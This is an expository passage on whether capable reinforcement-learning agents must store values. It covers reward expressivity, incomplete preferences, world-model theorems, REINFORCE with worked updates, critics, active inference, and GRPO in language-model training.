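Abel and colleagues devised an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or determines that none exists. They ran it on tasks defined by random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

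Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom, which forbids an earlier step from reversing a preference about a later one. An agent that should turn the same way in two rooms violates this axiom, because it should prefer left in room 2 after turning left in room 1, and right after turning right. The other four axioms can still hold, since the agent could give a utility of 1 to every history with matching turns and 0 to the rest. It would then have a utility for each whole history but no fixed reward for turning left in room 2, because the value of that turn depends on the turn in room 1.

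If the state includes the agent's choice in room 1, a reward for matching that choice in room 2 depends only on the current state and action. The example is therefore compatible with a value for every state. But it counts against a fixed value for every sensation, because room 2 looks the same whichever way the agent turned in room 1.

Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. An agent that judges its options by the average total minus more than twice the variance should choose the opposite, which means turning down a reward of 1 if the first reward was 1. The better second choice depends on the first reward, so again a Markov reward works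 only if the state includes the past.

Abel and colleagues also describe tasks that distinguish between policies that differ only in a state neither reaches. Under any reward, these policies have the same return from the starting state. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories. The example also means that an agent's performance is no evidence that it values situations it never reaches.

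### Incomplete preferences

The claim that a capable agent must have values for everything rests mostly on the completeness axiom, which requires the agent to compare any two lotteries over histories, including histories it has never experienced or imagined. The theorems assume, rather than prove, that a capable agent can make all these comparisons.

Many decision theorists doubt the completeness assumption. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews the reasons others have given for doing without it.

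Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job as a teacher and a job as a nurse. If she were indifferent, meaning she found the jobs equally good, an extra £100 a year for teaching would lead her to choose it. If she is still undecided after the raise, she was not indifferent. She prefers teaching with the extra £100 to teaching without it, but has no preference between nursing and either version of the teaching job.

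According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), defenders of completeness have often argued that people do choose in the end, but Aumann, Leonard Savage and others argued that rationality doesn't require completeness. The disagreement is partly about the word "preference". If a person's preference between two jobs is whichever one she ends up choosing, it is complete, because she will choose one, but it only describes her behaviour. If a preference is a comparison in her mind, she may not have one, even after she has chosen.

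A stronger defence of completeness is that others could exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences. In the classic example, the money pump, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can charge it a small fee for each swap until it is back where it started with less money. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) describes completeness as a strong assumption and transitivity as sufficient to rule out such cycles.

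Gaps can cause a different kind of loss. Suppose the woman has the teaching job with the extra £100. She has no preference between it and nursing, so she might agree to swap. She also has no preference between nursing and teaching without the £100, so she might swap again. She would then have a job she considers worse than the one she started with.

This happens only if she is willing to swap whenever she lacks a preference and ignores what she has given up. She can protect herself by refusing any option she considers worse than one she has already had. She would then turn down the second swap, and no series of swaps could leave her worse off by her own standards. She has to remember her past options, and her choice between nursing and ordinary teaching will depend on them, but she doesn't have to decide which of the two is better. Money pumps therefore give an agent a reason to coordinate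 its choices over time, which it can do without complete preferences.

Dropping completeness has a cost elsewhere. Theorists usually represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, and say that the agent prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility on all of them. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, and three prizes have these utilities:

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
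|---|---|---|
| Prize X | 4 | 0 |
| Prize Y | 0 | 4 |
| Prize Z | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 2 | 2 |

The agent prefers the coin toss to Z, even though it prefers neither of the possible outcomes, X and Y, to Z. This violates the negative dominance axiom, which requires an agent that prefers one lottery to another to prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both this axiom and Independence. An agent can therefore lack complete preferences, but any theory of how it should take risks has to give up either negative dominance or Independence, both of which are attractive principles.

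### One reward or several

An agent with several utilities might also learn from several rewards. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a response to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, Vamplew and colleagues argue for vector rewards, which have a separate number for each objective. Silver and colleagues consider a single number sufficient because it can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they treat methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases.

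Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, speed and energy use. Leaving energy aside, suppose a cautious route scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, a fast route scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and a balanced route scores 4 on both. If the taxi maximises a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights that add up to 1, the balanced route always totals 4 and the better of the other two totals at least 5. The taxi therefore never chooses the balanced route, although a sensible passenger might. It would choose that route if it ranked routes by the lower of their two scores. That lower score is still a single number, so the example is an objection to weighted sums and not to single numbers in general.

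Separate rewards also help when priorities change. A taxi that stores separate estimates of safety and speed can reweight them for a passenger in a hurry. If it stores only their total, it can't recover the parts and has to learn again.

A vector of rewards can also express tasks that a single reward can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards characterises that set. In the two-room task, let one reward be +1 for turning left in room 1 and −1 for turning left in room 2, and let a second reward be the opposite. Without discounting, matching choices total 0 on both rewards, while mismatched choices total +1 on one and −1 on the other. An agent that keeps both totals at 0 or above will therefore do the task.

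An agent with several objectives must combine them somehow to choose one action, but it need not combine them on one scale. A taxi could always take the safest route and consider speed only to break ties. No gain in speed would then make up for even a tiny loss of safety, which violates Continuity.

The taxi could also maximise speed as long as safety, on average, doesn't fall below 0. Bowling and colleagues show that such a constraint can violate Independence. Suppose option A scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, option B scores 3 and −1, and option C scores 0 and 1. The taxi prefers A to B, because B is too dangerous. Mixing A with C in equal parts gives averages of 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety, while mixing B with C gives 1.5 and 0. Both mixtures are safe enough, so the taxi prefers the one with B.

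*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that are free of incomparability and incommensurability, so anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals that involve either. An agent that must choose needs some rule for choosing, but the rule need not give each option an overall value. For example, shoppers can choose a car by ruling out the others one after another.

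### From description to mechanism

Even if all the axioms hold, the theorems describe an agent's preferences without describing what happens inside it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish the agent function, which specifies the action that follows each sequence of observations, from the agent program, which produces those actions on a particular machine. Different programs can produce the same function. A designer who measures performance by some utility function wants the program whose behaviour scores best, but that program need not contain the utility function.

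Limited computing power can even be a reason not to calculate values. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose judging a program by how well it does on a given machine in a given environment. By this standard, a quick rule that usually picks a good action can beat a careful calculation of values that finishes too late.

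The "How else?" argument also relies on limited resources, but to support stored values. For n goods, a common scale replaces n(n − 1)/2 exchange rates with n values. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because an agent with consistent rates doesn't have to store all of them. If a pear is worth two apples and a melon is worth three pears, a melon is worth six apples. An agent could store how many apples each other good is worth and work out the remaining rates from those n − 1 numbers. But apples would then be its common currency, so Sripada could count this agent as support for his view.

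A more serious problem is that an agent can store a policy instead of using a common scale or a list of exchange rates. It then never has to work out how much better one option is than another, and a neural network can represent the policy for a vast number of situations without a separate entry for each. But when a good changes, the agent may have to change its actions in every situation that involves the good, instead of correcting one value. The argument is therefore strongest where goods change often, but even there it supports only one value per good, not a value for every sound the agent hears.

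Storing values also doesn't guarantee that an agent can act on them. Suppose food is behind either a left door or a right door, both equally far away. The value of the agent's situation is the same in both cases, so an agent that has kept only this value can't tell which door to take. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) proves that a compressed description of a goal can preserve the best achievable value in every state and still lack the information needed to choose an action. Pressure to act well therefore favours keeping whatever information distinguishes good actions from bad ones, which may not be a state value.

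### What competence proves about world models

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove a result about what a capable agent must have learned. It concerns world models, by which they mean estimates of how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. Their theorem has conditions on both the environment and the agent:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
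- The agent sees the full state, and its actions follow from its history and its current goal without any randomness.
- For every goal made up of at most n sub-goals in sequence, including choices between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If n is greater than 1, an observer can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

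√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101 and about 0.024 when n is 1,001.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the lever sometimes sticks, so that a press at the tone turns on the light only 70 per cent of the time. The observer asks the agent to make ten such presses, and the agent's first action commits it to a bet that the light will come on either at most k times or more than k times. It succeeds if the bet is right. The observer repeats this with different values of k. When k is 6, a perfect agent bets on "more than 6", which has a 65 per cent chance, but when k is 7 it switches to "at most 7", which has a 62 per cent chance. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the observer infers that a press turns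 on the light with a probability of about 0.7.

Richens and colleagues also prove that this fails for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. In experiments with a randomly generated environment of 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

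This result requires more of the agent than ascribing a utility does. An observer can adjust a utility until it fits the agent, but the probabilities are facts about the environment, and an agent that got them wrong would lose its bets. The result does not show how the agent produces its choices. The observer uses only those choices, so an enormous lookup table that chose equally well would contain a world model in the same sense. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

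A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the full state, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes points out that, oddly, an optimal agent's choices still reveal the probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals refer to hidden states and have no deadline, so after its first bet the agent can succeed by moving at random, without ever noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the hidden world, and a penalty for delay might also make the theorem false.

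In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of bets. If one side of a bet has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the agent's success rate is 5 per cent below the best possible, it chooses the wrong side at most about 9 per cent of the time. Nayebi uses such limits to derive requirements for a world model and, when the agent can't see the full state, for memory that distinguishes histories calling for different bets.

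The results of Nayebi, Richens and colleagues, and Cifuentes imply that the policy of a sufficiently general agent contains enough information to work out values. They do not show that the agent must store values or ever work them out. If success counts as a reward of 1, with no discount, the chance of success is a value. So when a competent agent picks one side of a bet, we can infer that this side has the higher value, at least when the difference is large. An observer who has recovered the world model can also calculate the value of any state or action for any goal.

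Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. When the bulb in the lever box has burnt out, an agent that only has to get food can press every time without remembering whether it has already pressed. If it also has to bet on whether the next press will bring food, it needs to remember this.

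## Whether an agent can learn without storing values

An agent can learn to press a lever without estimating what a press is worth. It can try an action, see how much reward follows, and make the action more likely in proportion to that reward. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented a class of algorithms that work this way, called REINFORCE. Each update in these policy-gradient methods moves the policy, on average, in the direction that raises the expected return.

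### One update of REINFORCE

The policy has adjustable parameters, written θ (theta). In a neural network these are the weights. In the lever box, one number per action in each state is enough. This number is the action's preference, h, and the agent turns preferences into probabilities with the formula

π(press) = e^h(press) / (e^h(press) + e^h(wait))

Equal preferences give each action a probability of 0.5. Each round of learning has four steps:

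1. The agent follows its current policy until the trial ends, and records every state, action and reward.
2. For each action in the record, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed. This is the observed return, G.
3. It works out which change in the parameters would make that action more likely in that state.
4. It changes the parameters in that direction, by an amount proportional to G. It then throws the record away and starts again.

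As a formula, with the sum running over the steps t of the trial:

change in θ = α Σ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here α is the step size, and ∇ log π lists how fast the logarithm of the probability of the action taken changes with each parameter. For the preferences above, the rate for the action taken is 1 minus its probability, and the rate for each other action is the negative of its probability.

Suppose the light is on and the agent makes a single choice, which ends the trial. Pressing earns 1 and waiting earns 0. Both preferences start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the agent happens to press. The preference for pressing rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, and the preference for waiting falls by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability of pressing rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. If the agent had waited, the return would have been 0 and neither preference would have changed.

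On average, then, the preference for pressing rises by 0.025 per trial at first. This equals the step size times the slope of the expected reward, which at this point is 0.25 per unit of preference. The agent therefore moves towards a higher expected reward without estimating that reward. Williams stresses that the algorithms do this without even storing information that could be used to estimate the slope.

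After the update, the agent stores 0.05 and −0.05. Neither is an estimate of what an action earns. The gap between them keeps growing with practice. If the food were worth only 0.5, the agent would learn the same policy more slowly.

In this example the reward and the return are the same, because the trial ends after one choice. In the full task, a press at the tone brings only the light. If the agent presses twice and gets the food, the returns are 0.9 for the press at the tone and 1 for the press under the light, so the two preferences rise by 0.045 and 0.05. If the agent used the immediate reward in step 2, the press at the tone would count for 0 and the agent would never learn to prefer it. In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) suspect that behavioural scientists have overlooked the difference between reward and return because so many of their experiments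 involve single choices.

### What a baseline and a critic add

REINFORCE's updates are right on average, but individual ones can be badly wrong. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that this noise slows learning, so the agent may need many trials. The usual remedy is to subtract a number, called the baseline, from each return. The table shows the single-choice example with and without a baseline, first with the original rewards and then with 10 added to both.

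| Reward for pressing | Reward for waiting | Baseline | Change in preference for pressing if the agent presses | Change if it waits | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | +0.05 | 0 | +0.025 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| 11 | 10 | None | +0.55 | −0.5 | +0.025 |
| 11 | 10 | 10.5 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

If pressing earns a reward of 11 and waiting earns 10, an agent with no baseline that happens to wait treats the 10 as a success and cuts its probability of pressing from 0.5 to about 0.27, although pressing is better. With a baseline of 10.5, the agent treats 10 as a failure and 11 as a success, and every update is the right size.

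The baseline doesn't change the average update because probabilities always add up to 1. Any change that makes one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount, so a number subtracted equally from every action's return cancels out. In Murphy's derivation, for a baseline b(s) that depends on the state but not on the action,

Σ b(s) ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

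where the sums run over the actions. A common choice is b(s) = V(s), which leaves the advantage of each action on average.

To use V(s) as a baseline, the agent has to estimate it, for instance by keeping a running average of its returns in each state. It then has a stored value, which it uses only for learning. But a baseline can also be a fixed number or a temporary one. For example, some methods for training language models calculate the average score of several answers to the same question, use it as the baseline, and then discard it.

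Even with a baseline, the agent has to wait until the end of the trial to learn anything. A critic removes this wait by storing an estimate of V for each state and learning these estimates from temporal-difference errors. The same errors are used to train the actor, which is the part of the agent that holds the policy.

The agent that tosses a coin between pressing and waiting has a V(light) of about 0.91 and a V(tone) of about 0.74. When it presses at the tone, the light comes on and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.91 − 0.74, or about +0.07, so pressing at the tone becomes more likely before any food has arrived. If the agent waits instead, the error is about −0.07 and waiting becomes less likely.

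This works only if the critic's estimates are roughly right. On the first trial, a new critic that estimates 0 for everything gives no credit to the press at the tone, whereas REINFORCE gives it 0.9. On short tasks like this one, an agent may therefore do well enough without a critic.

In long tasks, later rewards can obscure the effect of a single choice. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices in a trial, each time picking at random between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, with no discounting. The first choice changes the return by 1, but the total of the other 99 rewards has a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would need about 200 trials of each first choice to reduce the standard error of the comparison to 0.5. An accurate critic removes this variation by replacing the later rewards with the value of the next state, which is the same whichever reward the agent took first.

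There is therefore a strong practical reason to store state values during learning when rewards come late or other events obscure the effect of an action.

### The case for value-free learning

Most models of animal and human learning assume that the learner compares stored values of actions. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose policy-gradient models as an alternative and review behavioural and neural findings that, in their view, these models explain with fewer assumptions. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* likewise reports that a REINFORCE-type model fitted the learning of nine mice better than a matched value-learning model did.

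Hayden and Niv (2021) make the most detailed argument in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They describe an agent with an actor and a critic that can choose among four actions, which bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor eventually settles on one of the two best actions, and its weights, which are its tendencies to choose each action, might end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The two equally good actions then have different weights, while some actions that differ in value have the same weight. Partway through learning, the weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, which don't match the amounts of juice either. Hayden and Niv conclude that such tendencies "cannot be read out as action values".

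Sripada, who disagrees with them, illustrates their point with rock-paper-scissors. The best policy against a skilled opponent is to play each move a third of the time. These probabilities would be the same for a prize of £1 or £1,000, so they contain no information about what a win is worth.

The game also shows that action values can lack information that a policy contains. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, each move is worth 0 on average against an opponent who plays all three equally often. An agent that knew only these values would have no reason to mix its moves, and could play rock every time, which the opponent could notice and exploit.

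Hayden and Niv's argument is about the values of options. The agent in their juice example still has a critic that stores the values of states, so the example doesn't show that an agent can learn without storing any values. REINFORCE without a baseline is a better example of that.

Hayden and Niv also use "value" in a narrower sense than reinforcement learning does. They mean the worth of a single item on a scale that covers all goods, which is closer to a reward than to an expected return. They accept that an agent needs a common scale to add up rewards of different kinds, but they deny that the brain routinely computes a value for each option and chooses by comparing these values.

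### Value at learning time

Fox and Loewenstein argue that policy-gradient methods are not free of value at all. They start from the theorem on which these methods rest, in which J is the expected return:

∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

The size of each change depends on Q, the value of the action. REINFORCE replaces Q with the observed return G, which is a single-sample estimate of Q. For example, when the coin-tossing agent presses at the tone, its return is 0.9 if it presses again at once, 0.81 if it first waits one step, and less if it waits longer. These returns average about 0.82, which is Q(tone, press). Fox and Loewenstein call such estimates "volatile" because the agent doesn't keep them from one trial to the next.

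They make a matching observation about methods like Q-learning, which store values but no separate policy. People still regard a Q-learning agent as having a policy, because it works one out from its values whenever it acts. In their view, every reinforcement learner alternates between evaluating its policy and improving it, and methods differ in which of the two results, values or policy, they store.

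They also dispute that policy-gradient models are simpler. A model that learns action values may need extra parameters to turn those values into choices, which counts against it in the usual statistical comparisons. But it can learn from each step as it happens, whereas a REINFORCE agent has to remember the whole trial. Learning from each step relies on stronger assumptions about the environment, though.

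Fox and Loewenstein trace the need for value to the objective. The agent aims to maximise its expected return, and value is defined as expected return, so any method has to measure success by value. Researchers who want a theory without value should therefore question the objective instead of switching algorithms. If an animal dislikes risk or discounts the future differently, the Bellman equation may not hold, and a value function in the usual sense may not exist. Policy-gradient methods can still work then, as long as the agent can judge how well a whole trial went.

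An example is the task of turning the same way in two rooms, which no Markov reward for single turns can express. A designer can instead score each complete walk, with 1 for matching turns and 0 otherwise. If the agent turns left twice, REINFORCE makes left more likely in both rooms. Whether the agent settles on always left or always right over many walks depends on chance. It learns the task from one score per walk, without a score for any single turn.

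Fox and Loewenstein are right that a learner needs some measure of success to maximise anything, but that measure need not be a value for each state or action. In the two-room task, the agent needs only a score for the whole walk.

Sripada gives two replies of his own. The first is that a policy does contain information about value. If a learner has found the best policy, its weights indicate which actions maximise expected value. This is true, but it would also be true of a lookup table copied from a book. By Sripada's own definition, a scale of value must also represent how much better one option is than another, and weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 don't represent that.

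His other reply is stronger. The return determines the direction and size of each change to the policy, allows comparisons between trials, and combines rewards from different sources, such as food and safety. These are the functions of a common scale of value, so he concludes that policy-gradient agents use one while they learn. They don't have to compare values when they act, so they can respond faster, which suits them to tasks like routine movement. Sripada extends the conclusion to all reinforcement learning algorithms, and regards the evidence for policy gradients in the brain as support for his view.

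This refutes the idea that a policy-gradient learner uses no common scale. However, the common scale is already in the rewards. Food and safety have to be in the same units before the agent can add them up, and Hayden and Niv accept this. Their disagreement with Sripada is therefore mostly about whether a scale that operates only during learning supports the theory that people choose by comparing values.

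### Whether an observed return is an internal value

While a REINFORCE agent updates its policy, the observed return meets the definition of a stored value, because it estimates Q, however poorly, and affects learning. But it exists only for the actions in the latest trial, and the agent deletes it before choosing again.

Lacking a lasting estimate can affect how an agent behaves. Suppose an agent in the single-choice box has learned to press with a probability of 0.95, and the engineer then stops supplying food. Every return is now 0. REINFORCE without a baseline has no expected return to compare this with, so it makes no further changes, and the agent keeps pressing at the same rate forever. An agent with a critic predicts a return of 0.95, gets 0, and becomes less likely to press. A small negative reward for each press would eventually make the REINFORCE agent press less too.

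An agent can learn the same way without even calculating a return. When it presses at the tone, it can give that action a mark of 0.5, the rate from step 3. Researchers call this mark an eligibility trace. The agent multiplies the mark by 0.9 at each step. When the food arrives, it multiplies the reward by the step size and by the current value of each mark. This gives 0.1 × 1 × 0.45 = 0.045 for the press at the tone and 0.05 for the press under the light, the same changes that REINFORCE made.

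Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge in a footnote that such variants don't represent value directly, but add that a mathematical transformation can recover it. In this example, dividing 0.45 by 0.5 gives the return of 0.9, but the agent never does this division. If a quantity counts as internal whenever an observer could calculate it from the agent's memory, there is little difference between stored and as-if values.

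The answer also depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is only the trained network, it never contained the return, which the training software calculated. Fox and Loewenstein take the agent to be the entire algorithm, including the part that updates the policy. This makes more sense for an animal, which carries its learning machinery with it, than for a network that engineers train and then copy to another machine without the training software.

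So a learner doesn't have to store values for its sensations and actions. The REINFORCE agents in these examples do need a numerical reward, or a score for the whole trial, but these measure what happened rather than what the agent expects.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search can produce capable agents without giving them any reward during their lives. An engineer creates a population of agents with different fixed policies, lets each one act for a while, and scores the results. The engineer then copies the most successful agents with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations.

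In the lever box, the agents could be two-row lookup tables. Of the four possible tables, only the one with "press" in both rows ever gets food. If the engineer keeps copying the agents that collect the most food in an hour, this table soon takes over the population. The agents need no reward input and no means of learning. Only the engineer evaluates anything, and the engineer evaluates whole agents rather than individual sensations or actions.

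The engineer can rank the agents and copy the better half without using a numerical scale, and a ranking alone isn't a scale of value in Sripada's sense. In natural evolution, animals that leave more surviving offspring become more common without anyone ranking them.

But a score for the whole agent contains no information about which of its actions were good, so the search can be very slow. Suppose a box has 20 lights that come on one after another, each needing a press, and food arrives only after the last. Only about one in a million random tables has "press" in all 20 rows, and the others all score 0, so the engineer can't tell a table with 19 correct rows from a table with none. An agent that tosses a coin at each step gets the food after about 40 steps on average, and REINFORCE can then give credit to every press.

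Evolutionary search can produce capable agents that don't store values, but those agents don't necessarily learn. If the engineer moves the food to another lever, an agent with a fixed table can't adapt, and the population can adapt only over new generations. In a world that changes within an animal's lifetime, evolution may favour animals that learn from reward. Evolution can also produce agents that store values if doing so helps them find food.

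### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that does not use reward. An agent has a model that predicts its sensations, and it tries to avoid surprise, defined as the negative natural logarithm of a sensation's probability under the model. A sensation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Because surprise is usually too hard to calculate, the agent minimises a related quantity, free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. It can do this by correcting its predictions or by acting to make them come true. A crude example would be a thermostat that predicted 20 degrees and switched on the heating to make the prediction true.

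In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) applied the theory to the mountain-car problem, a standard test for reinforcement learners. A car has to park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so the car must first reverse up the opposite hill to gather momentum. A reinforcement learner would normally be rewarded for reaching the top, and would have to learn that driving away from the goal can be worthwhile.

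Friston and colleagues instead specified a probability distribution over the car's positions and speeds, concentrated on the parking place. They then built a training environment with extra forces on the car and adjusted them until the car's long-run distribution came as close as possible to the desired one. In this environment, the car rolled back, gathered speed and ended up at the top without using its engine.

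The agent spent 16 trials in the training environment, where random pushes moved the car. It couldn't act, but it learned to predict how the car would move. The researchers then removed the extra forces, switched off learning and let the agent use the engine. The car no longer moved as the agent predicted, so the agent used the engine to correct the difference. It reversed up the opposite hill, drove to the top and stayed there, even when the researchers added a disturbance like a strong wind.

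Lowering the agent's confidence in its predictions had the effect one might expect from weakening a desire. When the researchers lowered it a little, the car rocked back and forth to build up more momentum than it needed. With less confidence, the car kept swinging around the bottom of the valley, and with even less it stopped working against gravity.

Friston and colleagues say that they did not need to invoke reward or value, but they describe the desired distribution, in passing, as a "value-function of states". In reinforcement learning terms, it is closer to a reward. The slope of the opposite hill has a low probability in the distribution because the car shouldn't end up there, but it has a high value because the car can get to the top from there. Taking the natural logarithm of the distribution converts it into a reward, so that a state with ten times the desired probability of another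 earns 2.3 more.

The distribution therefore replaces the reward. The researchers used it to design the training environment, but the agent doesn't contain it. They anticipate the complaint that they did all the hard work themselves, and answer that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". The agent stores its predictions of how the car will move, including the detour, and these function more like a policy than like values. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, reach the similar but more general conclusion that the best policies correspond to prior expectations about how the environment will change over time.

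Friston and colleagues also suggest that value is negative free energy. If so, an active inference agent does value everything it senses, since each sensation is more or less surprising. But this kind of value differs from expected return. When the drive goes as predicted, free energy can be as low at the start as at the end, whereas the discounted return rises as the car approaches the top. Free energy is more like the gap between a room's temperature and a thermostat's setting, which is a current error for the device to correct.

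The experiment is good evidence that an agent can carry out a plan with a detour, and resist disturbances, without storing estimates of future reward, but weak evidence that an agent could discover such a plan without them. The researchers gave the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, so it only had to learn their parameters, and they had already found the route by adjusting the forces. An agent that had to find the route by itself would need some way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and if it used the desired distribution for this, the distribution would be its reward. According to Sripada, researchers still dispute whether accounts of choice based on prediction do without value or covertly rely on it.

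## Whether language models trained on rewards contain values

The agents in the lever box show that learning without stored values is possible, but they face only two states and two actions. Language models are a harder case. They are the most capable systems trained partly by reinforcement learning, and many are trained without a critic.

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of human writing. Later, it writes answers to questions, and software rewards the good ones. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the probabilities are the policy. This design does not require an estimate of future reward, so if a trained model contains one, it must have developed inside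 the network during training.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Engineers who first trained language models on rewards mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method with a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as an alternative that has no critic. A language model's critic is usually another model of about the same size, so it takes a lot of memory and computing time. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token, because the reward tends to arrive only with the last one.

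GRPO compares answers with each other instead. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem, and the first and last are correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If the first answer contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the tokens of the mistake also get +1, and any sound steps in the second answer get −1.

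| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | – |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If a model answers a question correctly 99 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of its groups of 16 answers will be all correct. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a training set-up that keeps only the answers with a nonzero advantage and updates the model once it has collected enough of them.

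The advantage then goes into the quantity that training tries to raise, which for each token is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β × KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. With ε = 0.2, for example, if a token has a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.5, raising its probability above 0.6 doesn't increase the objective any further. KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model, and β weights this penalty. The penalty can still change the model when a group's rewards are identical.

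*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with this method. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of answers as a temporary baseline. This mean roughly estimates the value of the question, which is the state where the answer begins. GRPO does not estimate the value of any state in the middle of an answer.

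### The return of critics for long tasks

*DeepSeek-R1* also gives a reason to expect critics to do badly on long reasoning. A model that checks its own work may later retract what it has written, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward. On maths problems, PPO with the common setting λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ = 1 it did almost as well. This setting controls how much the advantages depend on the critic's estimates of later states. At λ = 1 they don't depend on those estimates at all, and the critic only provides a baseline.

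Critics can help more when a model works as an agent, for example by repairing a program over dozens of steps. According to *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a critic's estimates tend to be biased when tasks are long and rewards are rare, but GRPO can't distinguish the actions that decided the outcome from the irrelevant ones.

Several developers have gone back to critics for such tasks. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), about a programming model, explains that software often splits one working session into several samples with different beginnings, which leaves no natural group to compare. A critic also lets the developers penalise a single faulty tool call without penalising the whole session. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns from one attempt at a time instead of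 waiting for a group to finish. Single attempts give a noisy signal, so the method relies on a critic that has already been trained extensively.

*Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced that method without the pretrained critic. GRPO did better on reasoning problems that the model answers in one go, while the critic did better on agentic tasks after lagging at first because it was untrained. *FOCUS* (2026) improves a critic by making extra attempts from the states where they should most reduce the critic's errors. Its model scored 55.4 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, an information-search test, 7.2 points more than the best competing method.

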